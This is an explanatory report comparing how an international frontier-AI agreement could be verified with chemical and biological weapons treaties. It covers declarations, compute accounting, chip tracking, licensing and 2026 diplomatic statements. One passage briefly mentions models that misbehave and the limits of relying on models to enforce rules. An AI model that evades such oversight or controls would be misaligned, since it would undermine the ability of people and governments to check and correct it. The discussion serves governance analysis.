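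Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey how countries might check each other's compliance. Both worked at MIRI, which wants frontier training banned, but the paper gives their own views. They conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. Most of the methods still needed years of research at the time, but physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology, so an agreement would not have to wait until all of it is ready.

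### What developers would declare

Chemists agree on what thiodiglycol is, and a laboratory can identify it from a sample. Chips, data centres and training runs are similarly well defined, so they are the best candidates for an AI list. A list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, would be closer to what governments worry about. But Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is at an early stage, and two evaluators might disagree about whether a model has such a capability.

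Thresholds are a bigger problem. A tonne of thiodiglycol can make as much mustard gas in 2026 as it could in 1993, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing power. Suppose that each year a given capability needs a third as many operations as the year before. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028, and a threshold still set at 10²⁶ would miss it. Finke (2026) makes the same point about treaties that cap training in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models below the cap.

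The chemical rules suggest a partial remedy, since governments must declare some Schedule 2 plants that are too small for routine inspection. An AI agreement could require declarations above 10²⁵ operations and inspections above 10²⁶, the thresholds that the European Union and the American states, respectively, already use. If models just below the inspection threshold became dangerous, supervisors would at least know who was training them.

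Declarations should be the easiest part to copy. On the Schedule 2 timetable, for example, a developer with a data centre of 20,000 advanced chips would tell its government in autumn 2026 which large runs it planned for 2027, give at least a few days' notice of any extra run, and report early in 2028 on what it had done. Its forecasts would probably be less accurate than a chemical company's, because developers may extend or abandon a run when they see the results. Developers could declare a range of operations and correct it later.

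### What inspectors could check

The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in 2025 for thousands of declared sites. If ten AI developers had five large sites each, the same number of inspections would cover every site four times a year.

Inspectors could even stay permanently. The START I nuclear treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep inspectors at some of each other's facilities around the clock, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The inspectors checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. The later New START treaty relied instead on periodic visits and data exchanges, perhaps because a permanent presence is expensive.

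Counting chips and installing cameras to check that they stay in the building would need no new technology. A newer method would estimate each chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers in known places. This would spare companies some inspection visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", which resembles the mass balance at a chemical plant:

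chip-hours available = training + serving customers + other research + repairs and idle time + unexplained

The 20,000 chips provide 175.2 million chip-hours a year. If each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69.4 million chip-hours, or 145 days using the whole site. If a developer can account for all but 10 million chip-hours, the remainder is too small for a secret run of that size.

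The developer could falsify its register, so inspectors would repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They would have to do this in a data centre that every party trusted not to leak the developer's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could avoid the need for such a data centre by inferring a chip's work from its electricity use, but a government that wanted to cheat could probably disguise the pattern of use.

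Small gaps also add up across sites. Ten such sites that each left only 4 per cent of their time unexplained would together have 70 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the secret run if engineers could link the sites efficiently. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to make this easier, and warn that inspectors may have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. That would lengthen the short list of sites and raise the cost of inspection.

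One of their more promising ideas is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are small. Inspectors might let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The company could still serve customers from those chips but not efficiently combine many groups for a large training run. This would require physical access and small changes to existing equipment, but no access to the company's code.

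None of these checks would find undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since the supply chain is narrow. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, and past cases support this. According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

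### Secrets worth more than process data

An AI developer whose weights leak loses its main product, possibly to a criminal or foreign government, while a chemical company that loses process data to a competitor still has its factory and customers. Inspectors can count chips without access to the weights, but they need some access to a model to test it.

Secure hardware could reduce the risk. Some Nvidia chips can run a test in a sealed part of the processor that accepts only code both sides have approved. This hides the inspectors' questions from the developer and the weights from the inspectors. A digital fingerprint could confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined attack by a well-funded state.

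It would also be difficult to hide one AI company's figures among others. The OPCW reports many chemicals in broad ranges, and a national total can conceal what a single plant makes. But if a country has only three frontier developers, each can subtract its own figure from the total and make a good guess about the other two. An AI inspectorate might have to keep even national totals confidential, which would leave the public with less evidence that the system worked.

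The inspectorate would also need experts, whom AI companies already hire. Sofi describes an Anthropic vacancy for someone with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and a nearly identical one at OpenAI. These employees do much the same work as international verification officers but report to a company.

### Models after training

Supervision of thiodiglycol ends soon after an ink factory uses it, because a finished pen is of little use to someone making chemical weapons. An AI model, by contrast, keeps its capabilities however many people copy it, and a developer can increase them after the main training run with further training or better software tools.

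An inspection certificate could therefore be out of date within weeks. Developers could report major changes and repeat the tests before releasing the new version, as a drug company must report a change in its manufacturing process. This would work only while the developer controlled the model. Scher and Thiergart think a model in use is difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside a few secure data centres and watching those closely, which would rule out open-weight models.

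They also suggest training models to refuse any work that would break an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years' research, but perhaps extremely hard for more capable ones. It would be unwise to rely on models' good behaviour to enforce the agreement, because the agreement is partly meant to deal with models that misbehave.

### How fast the rules could change

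The Chemical Weapons Convention allows parties to change its technical annexes without amending the treaty. Even so, the addition of Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after an attacker used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. Finke puts the United States only about seven months ahead of China in frontier AI, a lead that a country could gain or lose several times while diplomats debated a threshold.

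Requiring consensus makes delays worse. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, every member must agree to any change in the lists. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates on its own. The Montreal Protocol has a better procedure. If its parties cannot agree on tighter limits for a chemical it already controls, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can bind them all. An AI agreement with the same rule could keep up with the technology, but the countries with the leading developers would have to accept that others might outvote them.

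The numbers could also stay out of the treaty. The notes in MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) suggest following the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

Supervisors would sometimes need to relax the rules as well. Finke found that none of the surveyed treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, specifies when its restrictions should end. If an AI treaty did, companies with money at stake would work hard to meet the stated conditions, whether or not their models had become safer. Finke would keep the limits for a fixed period, then have an organisation created at the start set the conditions for relaxing them. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a frontier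 data centre has been built so far. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

States can also refuse supervision altogether. In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have given it an inspection system much like the one for chemical weapons. Under the chairman's draft of March 2001, governments would have declared vaccine plants, high-containment laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected breaches.

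On 25 July 2001 the United States told the other negotiators that it could not support the draft, even with amendments. It argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheaters, because the equipment in a vaccine plant can also serve a weapons programme and a hidden laboratory can be very small. It also said the visits would put biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk. Of these objections, Wasil and colleagues mention only the risk to proprietary information. That September, newspapers revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

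The American pharmaceutical industry had opposed routine visits for years. One worry was that a visitor could take a few cells of a valuable production strain, which a competitor could then grow. Other governments also had reservations about the draft, and some wanted looser export controls in return for inspections, but the American refusal ended the talks.

The two main American complaints were hard to address together, since more thorough inspections would have caught more cheaters but also exposed more secrets. Opponents of an AI agreement could raise both complaints, saying that 5,000 hidden chips would defeat it and that a visit to a declared data centre would give foreign inspectors a chance to steal the model weights.

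| | Chemicals in 1992 | Biology in 2001 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | Tonnes of material | Little, because a few cells can grow into a stockpile | Chips and operations during training, little afterwards |
| Most valuable secret | A manufacturing process | A production strain | The weights |
| Position of industry | Publicly supported the treaty | American drug companies opposed routine visits | Divided |
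| Stake of leading governments | Armies had other weapons | Biodefence research | Military and economic advantage |

Training an AI model resembles chemical production because it happens on a large scale and uses equipment that outsiders can count. A finished model is more like a biological agent, since a thief needs only one small copy and can reproduce it without limit. An agreement based on chemical inspections would therefore be most effective before a model is released.

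The AI industry's attitudes are closer to the chemical case. Some AI executives have asked for oversight or a slower pace, although The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. But AI companies face no trade ban like the chemical treaty's that would make them want their governments to join.

The attitude of governments is the main obstacle. By the time the chemical treaty was ready, the United States had already promised to destroy its chemical weapons, and it had plenty of other weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They also argue that the problems of verifying AI restrictions may have no technical solution, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which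 kind of regime is most feasible. Trager was also lead author on the proposal to certify states.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. They argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, and in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. Even if both claims are right, each government would have to believe that the other saw its interests the same way. In 2001 the United States rejected the biological protocol even though most of its allies thought the country would gain from it.

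### Objections to licensing

The chemical treaty requires state approval only for certain production of Schedule 1 chemicals, so a country could adopt declarations and inspections for AI without licensing anyone. Licensing would go further by letting officials stop a dangerous training run before it began. Critics object that licensing would protect large companies from competition, slow down useful work and give governments too much power.

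When Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, some critics suspected that he wanted to shut out rivals. Licensing does burden small companies more. If audits and security cost $10 million a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 20 per cent for one with $50 million. A high threshold largely avoids this problem for now, because the imaginary run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a company that could afford that could probably afford the audit too. The threshold will protect small companies less as training gets cheaper. It also does not stop the largest developers from lobbying for conditions that suit their own methods, which is a reason not to let them write the tests.

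Nuclear power provides good evidence for the complaint about delay. American regulators took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. An AI developer that waited four years would have an obsolete model. A regulator could work to a short deadline, and a developer could apply when it began building its data centre, so that the review and construction overlapped. Under MIRI's draft treaty, mid-sized runs would be approved automatically if the regulator did not respond within 30 days. That protects developers from idle officials, but an understaffed regulator would approve runs it had not examined.

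Governments could also abuse their power to license. England required official permission to print books until 1695, and used this power to control opinion as well as to protect the printing trade. A government today could refuse a licence to a developer whose model criticised it, or grant one in return for access to users' conversations. Officials can already put heavy pressure on a developer without a licensing law, as the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable two models shows. Narrow legal grounds, written reasons and a right of appeal would help, and Anthropic's draft bill would make the American government persuade a judge before it blocked a model. But these safeguards need independent courts, which an AI treaty cannot create where none exist, so this objection has the least satisfactory answer of the three.

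### What governments have accepted

By early December 2026 governments had issued several international statements on frontier AI, but none of them legally obliged a developer to do anything.

| Text or meeting | Does it bind? | Developers or misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | No | Mainly developers |
| Singapore's framework convention, September | Only an idea so far; a convention would bind its parties | Both |
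| White House accord, September | No; it is voluntary | Developers |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue, September | A political commitment | Incidents and risks in general |
| Paris Declaration, November | No | Both, with specific commitments by developers |
| Bridgetown summit, November | No; it had no negotiated text | Risks in general, and countries' ability to manage them |

The first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is the closest to a chemical-style system. It asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes this as a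 call for binding oversight, but the text does not use the word "binding". Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, and the number of states later rose to 32. The original signatories did not include the United States or China.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the General Assembly on 26 September and included a UN framework convention among the options states should explore. He thought it was too late for a halt. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves numerical limits to later agreements. The ozone treaties worked this way, with a general convention in 1985 and limits on CFCs two years later. The process can stall after the first step, because states agree to a general convention much more readily than to limits.

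Nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, were the first signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much room to decline. All the signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The text covers misuse and loss of control, and it acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models. Google, Meta, xAI and the American and Chinese governments were not among the first signatories.

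The Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November had more modest aims. Secretary-General Guterres asked for a multilateral framework by 2027. According to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained beforehand that it would help countries build their own safety institutions and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Many countries lack such institutions. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that Guterres wanted comparable safety assessments, shared lessons from serious incidents and a global fund for training and expertise. Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI Safety* that 135 countries had mentioned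 AI in their General Assembly speeches that September, up from nearly 50 in 2025.

The US government prefers voluntary arrangements. The White House accord that the president signed with leading technology companies provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation. At the New Delhi summit in February, the United States signed the main declaration, although its delegation rejected global governance of AI. In Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute dismisses that declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises".

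CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. The terms so far commit them to little. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House had not given a starting date or defined which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement covers the states' own conduct and does not supervise any company. It is also a political understanding, in a field where binding rules have been hard to agree on. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, and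 efforts to negotiate a treaty on them recently suffered a setback, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would settle them or how they would apply. They could cover developers, terrorists or only the two countries' armed forces.
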